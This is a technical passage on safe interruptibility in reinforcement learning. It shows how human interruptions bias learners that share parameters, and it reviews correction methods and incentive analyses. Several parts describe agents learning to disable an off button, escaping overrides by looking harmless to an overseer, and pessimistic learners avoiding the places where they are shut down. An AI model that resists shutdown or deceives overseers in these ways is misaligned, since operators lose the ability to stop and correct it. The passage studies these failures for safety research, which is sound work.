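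Each interruption should force an action without ending the episode, and the log should record the executed action. Researchers should also keep the interrupted episodes, to avoid the bias described in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. A table of values trained on the same log would be a control. If its values also differed after the same amount of training, the cause could be too little data or a mistake in how the experiment represents interruptions.

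Conrad and colleagues' tests of simulated drones are a model for the comparison. They paired each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one that had the same starting conditions and random seed, and ran 500 pairs for each of four interruption schedules. They also varied the pattern of interruption while keeping the total at 20 steps, using one block of 20, two of 10 or four of 5. The drones had already finished training, so the tests measured the immediate effects of an interruption. To test learners this way, each pair would have to be matched from the first training step and start with the same network parameters.

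A further control could separate the effect of state-action frequencies from that of missing data. The researchers would sample an uninterrupted agent's log so that each state-action pair occurred as often as in the interrupted agent's log. If the network learned the same wrong values from this sample, the frequencies alone could explain them. Repeating the test with θ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 would show when the lack of examples becomes a separate problem.

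The final test would switch off the interruptions and compare the agent's choices and values, separately for places where people had intervened and places where they had not. Overestimates would be especially informative, because treating interruptions as a penalty may make an agent rate going out too low but would not make it rate going out above 5.4, the most it can be worth even if nobody intervenes. A value of 6.12 after interruptions in B would therefore suggest that the shared parameters caused the error.

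## Can the learner correct for where interruptions sent it?

A learner can give its updates different weights to make up for the experience that interruptions removed. In the two-cell yard, where carrying pays 8 in A and 2 in B, forcing the robot to return on three out of four visits to A lowers the estimate for carrying from 5 to 3.2. Four carries in B then remain for each one in A. If the learner counts each surviving carry in A four times, the estimate becomes

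(4 × 8 + 4 × 2) / (4 + 4) = 5,

and the robot goes out again. The uninterrupted learner reaches the same answer. It is still a compromise, because a single parameter can't represent both 8 and 2.

Deleting the interrupted episodes would not achieve this, because it distorts how often the remaining data lead from one state to another.

### Weights for actions

The factor of four is a ratio of two probabilities, the importance ratio

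ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) / INT_θ(π)(a | s).

In A, interruptions reduce the probability of carrying from 1/2 to 1/8, so ρ is (1/2)/(1/8) = 4 for carrying and (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7 for returning. The designer can calculate these numbers from I, θ and the interruption policy, but if θ changes, the log has to include its value at each step. When a person takes over a robot arm by hand, the probability of a takeover is unknown, so the learner has to estimate it.

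The policy in the numerator is the one the robot would follow without interruptions, including its exploration. If the numerator used the robot's greedy policy instead, and the robot currently valued carrying at 3.2, the greedy policy would be to return in both cells. Every carry would then have a ratio of 0, and the estimate would never change from 3.2.

Large ratios also make the estimate noisy. At θ = 0.99, the robot carries in an average of one in 200 visits to A, and each of these carries counts 100 times. After 200 visits to each cell, there is a 37% chance that the robot has never carried in A. The estimate is then 2, compared with about 5 after one carry in A and about 6 after two. At θ = 1, the robot never carries in A, so there are no carries there to reweight.

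### Weights for states

Action ratios are enough in the yard because the interruption comes after the robot has reached the cell, and the episode then ends. Suppose instead that carrying in A leads to a loading bay, where the robot makes further choices. If three out of four carries are overridden, the robot reaches the bay a quarter as often. Nobody interrupts it there, so every action ratio in the bay is 1, and the ratios do not correct the bay's reduced share of updates.

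The missing factor is the state ratio c(s), which is how often the agent would visit s without interruptions divided by how often it visits s with them. In the bay, c is 4. Action ratios close to 1 can compound into a large state ratio. In the 100-state chain that Hallak and Mannor use, no action ratio differs from 1 by more than about 4%, but the state ratio for the rightmost state is about 52.

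Their algorithm, COP-TD, multiplies each update by both ratios. For action values, the rule is

w ← w + α·c(s)·ρ(s, a)·[ target − Q_w(s, a) ]·φ(s, a).

Since c is usually unknown, the learner estimates it from the same steps of experience:

c(s′) ← c(s′) + α·[ ρ(s, a)·c(s) − c(s′) ].

This rule resembles temporal-difference learning run backwards, because it passes information from a state to its successor. The robot reaches A as often as it would without interruptions, so c(A) is 1. A carry from A has a ratio of 4, so the target for the bay is 4 × 1 = 4, which is correct.

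The learner could also multiply all the action ratios since the start of an episode, but such products vary enormously. With three interrupted states in a row at θ = 0.9, the one attempt in a thousand that succeeds gets a weight of a thousand. Learning c reduces this variance by averaging over many histories. It still needs data, since Hallak and Mannor assume that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take.

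In a large environment, c needs function approximation too, and its errors pass into the weights. Hallak and Mannor prove that if c is accurate to within a small fraction everywhere, the error in w is at most proportional to that fraction. They acknowledge that exact correction requires a state space small enough to store c in a table, in which case the values could be stored in a table too. In their mountain car test, the estimated ratios were less accurate for combinations of position and speed that the behaviour policy rarely visited. The rarely visited states in an interrupted agent's data may be the ones that most need correcting.

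Gelada and Bellemare adapted the method to neural networks by adding a discount factor g to the rule for c:

c(s′) ← c(s′) + α·[ g·ρ(s, a)·c(s) + (1 − g) − c(s′) ].

The extra term pulls c towards 1, which makes learning more stable but leaves the correction only partial. At g = 0.99, the rule looks back about 100 steps on average. In 100 steps, the target policy in the chain drifts only two places to the right, so most of the difference between the two distributions would remain.

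Tests of the correction on Atari games used data from a player that chose all its actions at random, a more extreme mismatch than most interruption schemes would cause. The correction improved play in Seaquest, Breakout and Pong, made no noticeable difference in Asterix and slightly worsened play in Space Invaders. In Pong, the learned ratios were sensible. They were high for frames in which the agent returned the ball, which a random player seldom does, and low for frames in which the opponent was about to score.

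In these experiments, multiplying the updates by the ratios made performance worse, probably because the updates became too noisy, so Gelada and Bellemare instead drew experiences with high ratios more often. This left large parts of the data almost unused, so they enlarged the store of experience to compensate. They also chose games in which random play explores enough to provide useful data, so the experiments don't test what happens when important experience is missing.

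### Methods that restore stability

Emphatic temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, replaces the learned function c with a single running number F. In the form that Hallak and Mannor give, each update is multiplied by F·ρ, and F changes at every step:

F ← (1 − β) + β·ρ(s, a)·F,

where β is between 0 and 1. If β equals g, the average of F in each state satisfies the same equation as Gelada and Bellemare's ratio. The two methods therefore aim for the same partial correction.

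Emphatic weighting stabilises the example with estimates w and 2w. At γ = 0.9, learning in that example converges only if the second state gets more than twice the weight of the first. With β = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, emphatic weighting gives the second state 29 times the weight, and the ratio stays above 19 however close θ comes to 1.

The drawback is again noise. At θ = 0.5, each completed step in the second state has a ratio of 2, so F nearly doubles. It starts at 0.1 in the first state and reaches about 112 if the agent completes ten steps in the second state without interruption, which happens about once in a thousand visits. For this β, the variance of F is infinite once θ exceeds 0.19. A smaller β reduces the variance but also weakens the correction. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2017) reports a similar trade-off on mountain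 car. Emphatic learning ended with a lower error than ordinary temporal-difference learning, but with off-policy data it took significantly longer.

Gradient methods leave the weights alone and change the direction of the update. They minimise the projected Bellman error, which *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) writes as

E[δφ]ᵀ · E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ · E[δφ],

where δ is the difference between target and estimate. The expression is zero at the TD fixed point. A common version, TDC, uses the update

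w ← w + α·ρ·[ δ·φ(s) − γ·h(s)·φ(s′) ],

where h(s) is a second learned estimate, of the average δ in state s. The second term takes into account that changing w also moves the target.

In the example with w and 2w at θ = 0.5, one usable update in each state raises w by 0.4αw under ordinary Q-learning. If h has already settled, the gradient method lowers w by 0.032αw, so it converges, but slowly. Ordinary Q-learning switches from convergence to divergence at θ = 1/3. The gradient method slows further as θ approaches 1/3, and at exactly 1/3 it doesn't change w at all.

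In the yard, gradient learning without importance ratios would still settle on a value of 3.2 for carrying, because it converges to the same fixed point as ordinary learning and D is unchanged. The 2020 paper's variant, TDRC, keeps h close to zero so that the algorithm behaves like ordinary temporal-difference learning where that works well. According to *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), TDRC also has the same fixed points as TDC in the linear case.

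Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* that deep learning has rarely used gradient methods despite their strong guarantees, and they extend these methods to targets that span several steps. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) describes a theoretical difficulty that remains when the policy is learned separately. Gradient methods already learn two sets of parameters at different speeds, and the policy adds a third, with all three depending on one another.

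#### When a penalty backfires

The target-network method of Zhang and colleagues obtains stability from a penalty η on large parameters. It updates the target network slowly and converges to the solution of

( ΦᵀD(Φ − γP_πΦ) + ηI )·w = ΦᵀD r,

where I is the identity matrix. D is still there, so interruptions still affect the answer.

The penalty can also make the learned values worse. In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter construct a three-state environment whose values can be represented almost exactly with two parameters. For one distribution of the data, the learner never does better than guessing zero for every state, whatever the penalty. For another, the solution is finite without a penalty but grows without limit as the penalty's strength, η, approaches 0.063. Zhang and colleagues' error bound still holds in this example, but it is about 2,000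 times the error from guessing zero.

Manek and Kolter also found sets of distributions for which no single penalty works well. This is a particular problem for an interrupted agent because its data change as θ rises, so a penalty tuned at θ = 0.5 may be harmful at θ = 0.99. Learning the emphatic weights does not avoid the problem. In another of their examples, a penalty on the model that learns these weights distorts them enough to make the value estimates useless.

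#### The nearest stable distribution

In *Projected Off-Policy Q-Learning (POP-QL) for Stabilizing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Roderick, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to the data's weights that makes learning stable, rather than trying to recover the uninterrupted distribution. POP-QL approximates the distribution closest to the data among those that meet a condition, due to Kolter, under which repeated updates converge. It also adjusts the policy so that the weights stay small.

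On a small grid with 64 state-action pairs and 63 features, ordinary Q-learning diverged as the data moved away from the target policy. POP-QL remained stable, and the weights it gave the samples differed only slightly from those in the data. Results on standard datasets were mixed. On the hopping robot, POP-QL scored 20 with data from a random policy, while conservative Q-learning scored 1. When some of the data came from an expert, POP-QL scored 10 and conservative Q-learning scored 46.

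POP-QL would not correct the estimate in the yard example. Its weights depend on the features of a state-action pair and of what follows it. Carrying in A and carrying in B have the same features and both end the episode, so they get the same weight and the estimate stays at 3.2.

### Staying with actions in the data

No reweighting can make up for missing state-action pairs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives an example in which a method that learns weights for the data fails even with infinite data. The agent can go left or right, and both can lead to the best possible return. Going right leads to a state where the data contain no actions and a wrong action lowers the return. Without an extra regularising term, the method may still learn a policy that goes right.

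Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues propose, restricts the maximum in the target to actions that occur in the data for that state:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max Q(s′, b) ], where the max is over actions b for which (s′, b) is in the data.

On the ramp, where the supervisor always prevents speed 3, the maximum covers only speeds 1 and 2. The value of driving on from the corridor is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is correct, and the robot takes the lift.

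The same restriction has a different effect in the yard. Suppose θ is 1 in cell A and each cell has its own table entries. The log for A contains only returns, so the constrained learner values A at 4, although carrying there would be worth 8. It then values going out at 0.9 × (4 + 4)/2 = 3.6, so the robot stays indoors for 4, even though the true value of going out is 5.4. Like Sarsa, the learner has treated the interruption as a permanent limit on what it can do.

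Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, given a log of complete episodes, the constrained learner does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. An interrupted agent's behaviour policy includes the interruptions, so the proof guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as an agent that people keep stopping.

With a table and θ below 1, a single carry in A lifts the restriction. The version for neural networks can still exclude carrying, because it trains a model to propose actions that are likely in the data and then chooses the proposal with the highest value. If an accurate model proposed ten actions per visit to A at θ = 0.99, they would include carrying only about 5% of the time. Going out would then be worth about 3.7, even if the two actions in A had their correct values of 8 and 4.

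In the original experiments, which had no interruptions, this version performed at least as well in every task as the policy that collected the data, and its value estimates were stable.

### A penalty for rare actions

Another way to avoid overrating untested actions is pessimism, which means lowering an estimate when few data support it. A common penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action occurs, because random error in an average shrinks at that rate.

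An invented example shows how this affects an interrupted agent. Suppose a table holds the correct values for cell A, 8 for carrying and 4 for returning, and we subtract 40/√n from each, where n is the number of times the log contains that action in that cell. Over 200 visits, the uninterrupted robot carries 100 times and returns 100 times, so both penalties are 40/10 = 4, and carrying scores 4 while returning scores 0. If interruptions override three out of four carries, the log contains 25 carries and 175 returns. Carrying then scores 8 − 40/5 = 0, which is lower than returning's score of 4 − 40/√175, or about 0.98.

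The robot therefore prefers to return, which is what the human has been forcing it to do. This example has no shared parameters, the log is accurate, and ordinary Q-learning would rank the actions correctly. The interruptions affect the learned values because of the correction for extrapolation error.

With this penalty, the effect wears off as data accumulate. The next table shows how long this takes, based on expected numbers of carries and returns.

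| Share of carries overridden | Visits to A before carrying scores higher | Carries completed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 18 |
| 75% | 310 | 39 |
| 90% | 1,190 | 59 |
| 99% | 17,300 | 86 |
| 99.9% | 191,000 | 96 |

These figures assume the robot keeps choosing to carry half the time. If it explores less and less, as under Orseau and Armstrong's first schedule, the wait can be far longer. The unfavoured action that an agent tried 3.6 times in a million visits would have a penalty of about 21.

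A designer could base the penalty on how often the robot chose an action instead of how often it carried the action out. Carrying would then score 4 and returning 0, as they would without interruptions. But on the ramp, the robot often chose speed 3 and never executed it, so this penalty would soon fade and leave the overestimate uncorrected. Interruptions keep the robot from learning what an action does, and a penalty strong enough to guard against that ignorance also discourages good actions that people have blocked.

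#### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build pessimism into the training objective. To the usual squared error, their main version adds, for each state,

κ·[ log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Σ_b p(b | s)·Q(s, b) ],

where p(b | s) is the share of action b in the data for that state and κ sets the strength. The first term is close to the highest estimate, so reducing it pushes down whichever action looks best. The second pushes up the actions that are common in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough κ keeps the learned value of a policy at or below its true value. In their experiments, the method often led to policies with two to five times the return of earlier ones.

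In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − κ·[ m(a)/p(a | s) − 1 ],

where m(a) is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of such terms over all actions. The penalty depends on p, and so on the interruption scheme. For κ = 2, the uninterrupted robot values carrying in A at 6.7 and returning at 5.3. With three out of four carries overridden, the values are 4.0 and 4.6, so the ranking reverses. This happens for any κ above 7/6, whereas without interruptions no κ reverses it.

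More data of the same kind don't help here, because p is a share and doesn't grow with the amount of data. The designer has to lower κ as the data grow. Kumar and colleagues note that the κ needed for their guarantee shrinks with more data, but an interrupted agent gains data about the blocked action slowly.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the gap between learned and true values as a measure of how far the learned policy is from the behaviour policy. For a policy that always takes one action, that measure is 1/p − 1, up to a cap. In cell A, it is 1 for carrying without interruptions, 7 when three out of four carries are overridden, and 199 at θ = 0.99. The paper also reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated walking and running tasks when random data made up a larger share of a mix with expert data. Forced actions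 could dilute an agent's data in a similar way.

### Supplying the missing experience

Where interruptions have removed every example of an action, the learner needs new data. It could get this data by starting some training episodes in the interrupted states at a time when nobody has to step in. For every 100 ordinary visits to each cell, the yard robot would need 75 extra uninterrupted visits to A to restore the balance between the cells. With 200 extra visits, it would have too many carries from A, and the estimate would rise to about 6.2 unless the learner also reweighted the data.

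These extra visits have to cover the states that interruptions kept the robot from visiting. People interrupt the robot in A because forklifts cross there, so the designer would schedule the extra visits for times when there are no forklifts. If the robot can see forklifts, the empty yard is a different state from the yard with forklifts in it, and what the robot learns in the first carries over to the second only through the shared parameters.

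In *Enter the Matrix*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose letting the agent finish the interrupted activity in a simulation. When someone presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulated copy of the environment, where the agent keeps acting, earning reward and learning. Meanwhile, a human steers the real machine to safety.

Switching back takes two phases, because the real machine may be far from its work. First, a non-learning copy of the agent drives the machine back while the learning agent stays in the simulation. Once the machine reaches a state with the highest reward seen so far, the learning agent takes over again. Otherwise, the learning agent would experience the journey back as lost reward.

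Riedl and Harrison tested this with tabular Q-learning in a small grid. The agent earned 10 points per step in a work cell and lost 1 point per step elsewhere. It could disable the button by going to it.

| Condition | Points in a 1,000-step trial | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
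| Simulation with two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The points in the simulation rows include reward that the agent earned only in the simulation. With immediate return, the agent also learned to disable the button when the button was in a different place and steps outside the work cell carried no penalty, but it did not learn this with the two-phase return.

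The learner in the third row probably treated being steered away as part of the environment. The theorem for tabular Q-learning doesn't cover that case, so the row need not contradict it.

For a learner with shared parameters, continuing in simulation could hide the loss of reward and also add the carries that interruptions remove from cell A, even at θ = 1, which would bring the estimate back to 5. But every carry from A would then be simulated, so if the simulator gave a reward of less than about 6.9 for a carry that is really worth 8, the robot would stay indoors and no real carry in A would reveal the mistake. The two-phase return also leaves the real return journey out of the training data, which changes d again. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and they leave tests with camera images and function approximation to future work.

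## Which part of the safe-interruptibility guarantee survives?

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem implies that, for a tabular learner, interruptions don't enter the update target, don't change the values the learner ends up with, and don't give it an incentive to avoid or seek them. With shared parameters, the target is still independent of interruptions, but the values may not be. Whether the learner then has such an incentive depends on how we define an incentive.

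### An update rule that ignores interruptions

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define safe interruptibility by how agents update rather than by what they end up learning. They needed this definition because they study several agents learning at once, and the best policy for each depends on the others. In their example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is too close behind. Since braking slows both cars, Bob's car learns to follow closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake.

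Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions:

- **Exploration:** for every interruption function and interruption policy, there is a sequence of bounds θ that rises to 1 while the agents still execute every action in every state infinitely often.
- **Update:** once we know the current values, the state and the executed action, θ tells us nothing more about the next values:

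P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t).

Q-learning meets the update condition because the reward and next state depend only on the state and the executed action. Ordinary Sarsa does not meet it. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a single agent with a suitable update rule satisfies the whole definition if its exploration decreases slowly enough.

They assume a table, but the argument for the update condition also works with parameters w in place of Q. The condition takes s_t and a_t as given, however, and so places no restriction on how often each pair occurs. Averaged over the data, the change in w is

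E[change in w | w] = Σ d(s, a)·E[change in w | w, s, a].

The update condition keeps θ out of the last factor, but θ still affects d. The yard robot uses one parameter for carrying in both cells A and B, so this effect can make it learn the wrong value even when it meets both conditions. Suppose people interrupt it in A under the first of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with 1 − θ equal to 1/√n at the n-th visit. After a million visits to each cell, it has carried about 1,000 times in A and 500,000 times in B. Its estimate for carrying is about 2.01, compared with 5 without interruptions.

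El Mhamdi and colleagues infer from their definition that the fixed points of learning do not depend on θ. Their fixed points are values at which the expected update is zero for every pair separately. No such point exists in the yard, because the parameter would have to equal both 8 and 2. The parameter instead settles where the updates average to zero across pairs, and that point depends on θ.

"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges part of this problem. It notes that interruptions can cause some state-action pairs to be updated more than others, which may favour one equilibrium where several exist. It also warns that a neural network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into, and suggests replaying more experience from times when the agents have not been interrupted for a long while.

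This would not help in the yard, where the time since the last interruption does not affect whether the next one occurs. If people override three out of four visits to A, the robot carries there a quarter as often as in B, even after a long period without interruptions. The remedy suits cases where an interruption displaces the agent for some time, as in the 100-state chain with overrides on 4% of steps. But the agent in that chain needs about 1,000 steps to drift 20 places, and the probability of going that long without an override is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

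El Mhamdi and colleagues also describe learners that fail the update condition and resemble the yard robot. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Neither sees the other's choice. People interrupt the second agent by forcing it to choose 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, the first agent's chance of a reward for choosing 0 is ε(1 − θ)/2, so the reward for the same action depends on θ. The first agent cannot tell an interruption of its partner from a change in the environment.

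An approximator that gives A and B the same features similarly cannot tell them apart. Given the true cell, the reward for carrying does not depend on θ. But the approximator can only distinguish "carrying somewhere in the yard", for which the average reward is 5 without interruptions and 3.2 when people override three out of four visits to A. The update condition therefore holds for the true states but fails for the states as the learner represents them.

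### The same learner without interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's original definition requires the learner to approach the best possible policy. The yard robot does not meet this requirement even without interruptions, because its single parameter for carrying limits it to 4.5 per episode, while the best policy earns 5.4.

A fairer comparison is with the same learner, uninterrupted. Let π_t^θ be the agent's own policy after t steps of training under an interruption scheme, and π_t^0 the policy that the same learner reaches after t steps without interruptions. We can then call the learner safely interruptible relative to its approximator if, for every interruption function and interruption policy, some sequence θ_t that tends to 1 gives

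V^{π_t^0}(s) − V^{π_t^θ}(s) → 0 for every state s,

with probability 1. Both values assume that nobody interrupts the agent from then on. For a table, the uninterrupted learner approaches the best policy, so the restated definition agrees with the original one.

The next table makes this comparison for the yard robot when interruptions force it to return on three out of four visits to one cell. Earnings are per episode, for episodes that start indoors after the interruptions have stopped.

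| Reward for staying in | Where people interrupted | Earnings after uninterrupted training | Earnings after interrupted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | B | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | B | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Only the second row meets the definition. In the third row, the robot correctly stays in, but if someone put it in A, it would return for 4, whereas the uninterrupted robot would carry for 8. A slower schedule doesn't help, because carries in the interrupted cell make up a shrinking share of the data whenever θ tends to 1.

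The definition can still be met. With importance ratios, the robot's estimate for carrying approaches 5 under the schedule above. After a million visits to each cell, the estimate is typically within about 0.06 of that value, and the robot makes the same choices as the uninterrupted robot in all four rows.

For a neural network, comparing one interrupted run with one uninterrupted run is not enough, because two uninterrupted runs with different random seeds may also end in different policies. The comparison should include many runs of each kind. If leaving the robot uninterrupted is unsafe, the comparison has to take place in a simulator or an empty yard.

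If the agent has a memory, the state s must include its contents. When Conrad and colleagues gave their drones' policy information about the interruption, their best version reduced collisions after overrides by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. An agent may therefore need to know that it was interrupted in order to act well afterwards. This is compatible with safe interruptibility as long as the agent does not use the information to prevent the next interruption.

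### What the influence diagrams leave out

Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams to determine when a learner has an incentive to avoid modification of its actions. In these diagrams, nodes represent decisions, chance events and rewards, and arrows represent direct causal influence. One node is P_A, the rule that turns the agent's policy into executed actions. The policy has an incentive to respond to P_A only if two routes lead from P_A to the same reward, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. The second route makes P_A relevant to the reward, and the first allows the policy to adapt to P_A to increase that reward.

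The override rule affects which actions the agent executes, and therefore its rewards. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an algorithm that maximises the reward it actually receives can exploit this. The agent can steer towards states where overrides are less restrictive, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy to escape an override, for instance by making the policy look harmless to an overseer who inspects it. Ordinary Sarsa has only the incentive to steer, because it takes account of overrides at later steps but not at the current one.

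Q-learning's objective corresponds to a diagram in which actions come straight from the policy. P_A then has no route to the rewards that bypasses the policy, so there is no incentive. The drawback is that, for the same reason, such a learner will not learn to avoid damaging itself if the damage changes which actions it can execute.

With shared parameters, P_A also affects the policy through the training data:

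P_A → executed actions → d → w → policy.

Langlois and Everitt's diagram already has an arrow from P_A to the policy, because they treat a learning algorithm as a mapping from one to the other. Changing P_A does not affect the final choices when the robot learns with a table and unlimited data, but it does in the yard. Even so, adding the data to this arrow creates no second route to the reward, so by their criterion the robot responds to interruptions without having an incentive to. They say that their diagrams show what an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the process that generates its data.

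This omission is open to challenge. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two diagrams can describe the same probabilities but imply different incentives, and that only the one with the full causal structure implies the correct ones. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues give an example of a diagram that omits a path through past data. A recommender system maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not actual clicks. The original diagram implied that the system had no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if designers fit the model to past clicks, how recommendations change opinions affects the model, and through it the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on such diagrams and list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications affected.

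The yard robot has a similar structure, since its greedy policy maximises learned values and interruptions change those values by changing the training data. Kenton and colleagues analyse a related system, in which a critic predicts rewards and an actor follows the critic's advice. The actor's policy can depend on the environment through the critic, even when the actor's objective does not depend directly on the environment. A diagram of the whole training process should therefore include the path from interruptions through the data to the policy.

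*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses one diagram for the world in which an agent collects data and another for the imagined world in which it plans. The stop button works only in the first, so the planner has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button. A mistake in what the agent has learned can still make it damage the button as a side effect, which Holtman lists as a learning system failure, separate from an incentive. In these terms, the data path explains the yard robot's policy but is not part of what the robot tries to achieve.

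### Is staying indoors avoidance or a mistake?

Kenton and colleagues propose testing whether a system is trying to influence something by asking whether it would adapt if its actions influenced the world differently. Since a trained policy is usually fixed, they apply the test to the training process. The yard robot adapts in this sense, because it stays in after training with frequent interruptions in A and goes out after training without them. To find out whether it adapts in order to avoid interruptions, we need a case where avoiding interruptions and acting on distorted values would lead to different choices.

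Suppose an interruption shuts the robot down on 90% of its visits to one cell. The shutdown is a separate action that only the human can trigger, and it gives a reward of 0. Staying in gives a reward of 4. The next table compares three learners and shows the value each assigns to going out.

| Learner | Shutdowns in A | Shutdowns in B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives during interruptions | 2.16, stays in | 3.78, stays in |
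| Q-learning with a table | 5.40, goes out | 5.40, goes out |
| Q-learning with one parameter for carrying | 3.60, stays in | 6.71, goes out |

The first learner avoids the yard wherever the shutdowns occur, while the last learner avoids it only when they occur in A. With shutdowns in B, the last learner values going out more than an uninterrupted robot would, even though the shutdowns reduce its reward. It is therefore reacting to the missing carries rather than the lost reward.

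This supports calling the distortion an ordinary learning error and suggests that it should shrink as the learner improves. With a second parameter for carrying, the robot would value going out at 5.4 and leave in both cases. A better reward maximiser, in contrast, would find more ways to avoid being shut down.

But the cause makes little difference to a supervisor who needs the robot outside. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, requires that an interrupted agent not learn to avoid future interruptions. The robot fails that standard when the shutdowns are in A. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. The yard robot meets this requirement because its button still works, but the same kind of error could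 make a different robot overrate an action that disables the button.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a similar effect in an experiment without interruptions. A Q-learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In each round, defecting gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating, but having cooperated in the previous round adds 1. With γ = 0, the target contains only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

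The agent cannot see its previous move, so it learns one value for each action regardless of that move, just as the robot has a single parameter for carrying. After a run of defections, most of its recent experience of defecting has a reward of −0.5, while after a run of cooperation, most of its experience of cooperating has a reward of 0. The learned value of cooperating can therefore equal or exceed that of defecting, although defecting earns a higher reward after either previous move. This makes the agent appear far-sighted even though its learning target excludes future rewards.

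Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn it more often than by chance. With shutdowns in A, the incentive to stay in is present, because staying in earns 4 and going out earns at most 2.16. It is not revealed to the Q-learner, because with enough capacity the robot would go out. This definition distinguishes the robot's mistake from a revealed incentive, but only by considering a more capable learner than the designer has.

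Selecting among trained agents can turn the mistake into something closer to an incentive. Krueger and colleagues also trained groups of learners that considered only the current reward, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. In large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the same learners almost never did without selection. Suppose a designer trains several robots with shutdowns in A and keeps the one that earns most. A robot that has wrongly learned to stay in earns 4, while one that has learned the task correctly earns 2.16. The designer would keep the first, even though without interruptions it earns 4 and the second earns 5.4. The designer can avoid this by using uninterrupted tests to choose between robots or training settings.

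Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to rotate learners through several copies of the environment, so that an agent doesn't experience the results of its own earlier actions. Rotation would not help the yard robot, because people interrupt it in the same cell in every copy.

### Exploration, direction and rare interruptions

Any change in exploration also changes d. The uninterrupted learner would therefore learn different values if it explored differently, so it is not a uniquely correct standard. Interruptions still pose a special problem. Exploration normally fades, which brings the data closer to what the agent's own greedy policy would produce, but when θ tends to 1, the data in the interrupted states move away from that policy and stay away. People also choose where to interrupt, usually where a wrong value could be dangerous.

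The bias has no fixed direction, since interruptions in the yard can make the robot either too reluctant to go out or too eager. This is good evidence against a general drive to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't make the errors cancel out, because a robot works in one yard, where people tend to interrupt it in the same places.

For some algorithms, the bias has a direction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that optimism encourages a learner to leave the current data distribution, while pessimism encourages it to stay. An optimistic learner will therefore tend to keep trying an action that people block, and a pessimistic one will tend to avoid it.

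*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows how strong the pessimistic tendency can be. An agent in a small grid should reach a key and avoid lava, and the recorded episodes end early whenever the agent touches lava. A pessimistic learner reached the key even when the researchers replaced all the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. It learned to avoid the lava because it treated short episodes as the worst outcome.

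If a shutdown ends the log, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will avoid the places where people shut it down. Li and colleagues prove that such a learner approximately maximises reward subject to the constraint of staying within the data in the long run. Interruptions can change this constraint by changing which states and actions are in the data. The objective itself then depends on the interruptions, so the learner has an incentive to avoid those places. Li and colleagues regard the tendency to stay within the data as useful when the data are safe, but warn that data biased against the user's intentions can lead to the wrong behaviour even with correct rewards.

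Finally, rare interruptions matter little in the yard. If people force a return on 5% of visits to A, the value of going out falls only from 4.5 to 4.43, and the robot still goes out. More generally, suppose all episodes have the same length, the agent's own policy stays fixed, and people interrupt at most a share p of the episodes. Then no state-action pair's share of the data can change by more than p, because the interruptions don't affect the other episodes.

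That bound does little to protect state-action pairs that are already rare. If an action occurs in only 1% of episodes, interrupting those episodes can remove it from the data entirely. The bound also doesn't cover tasks that aren't divided into episodes, where small displacements add up, as they did in the 100-state chain. The effect of interruptions therefore depends more on how often people override a particular action, and how long the agent takes to recover, than on the total number of interruptions.
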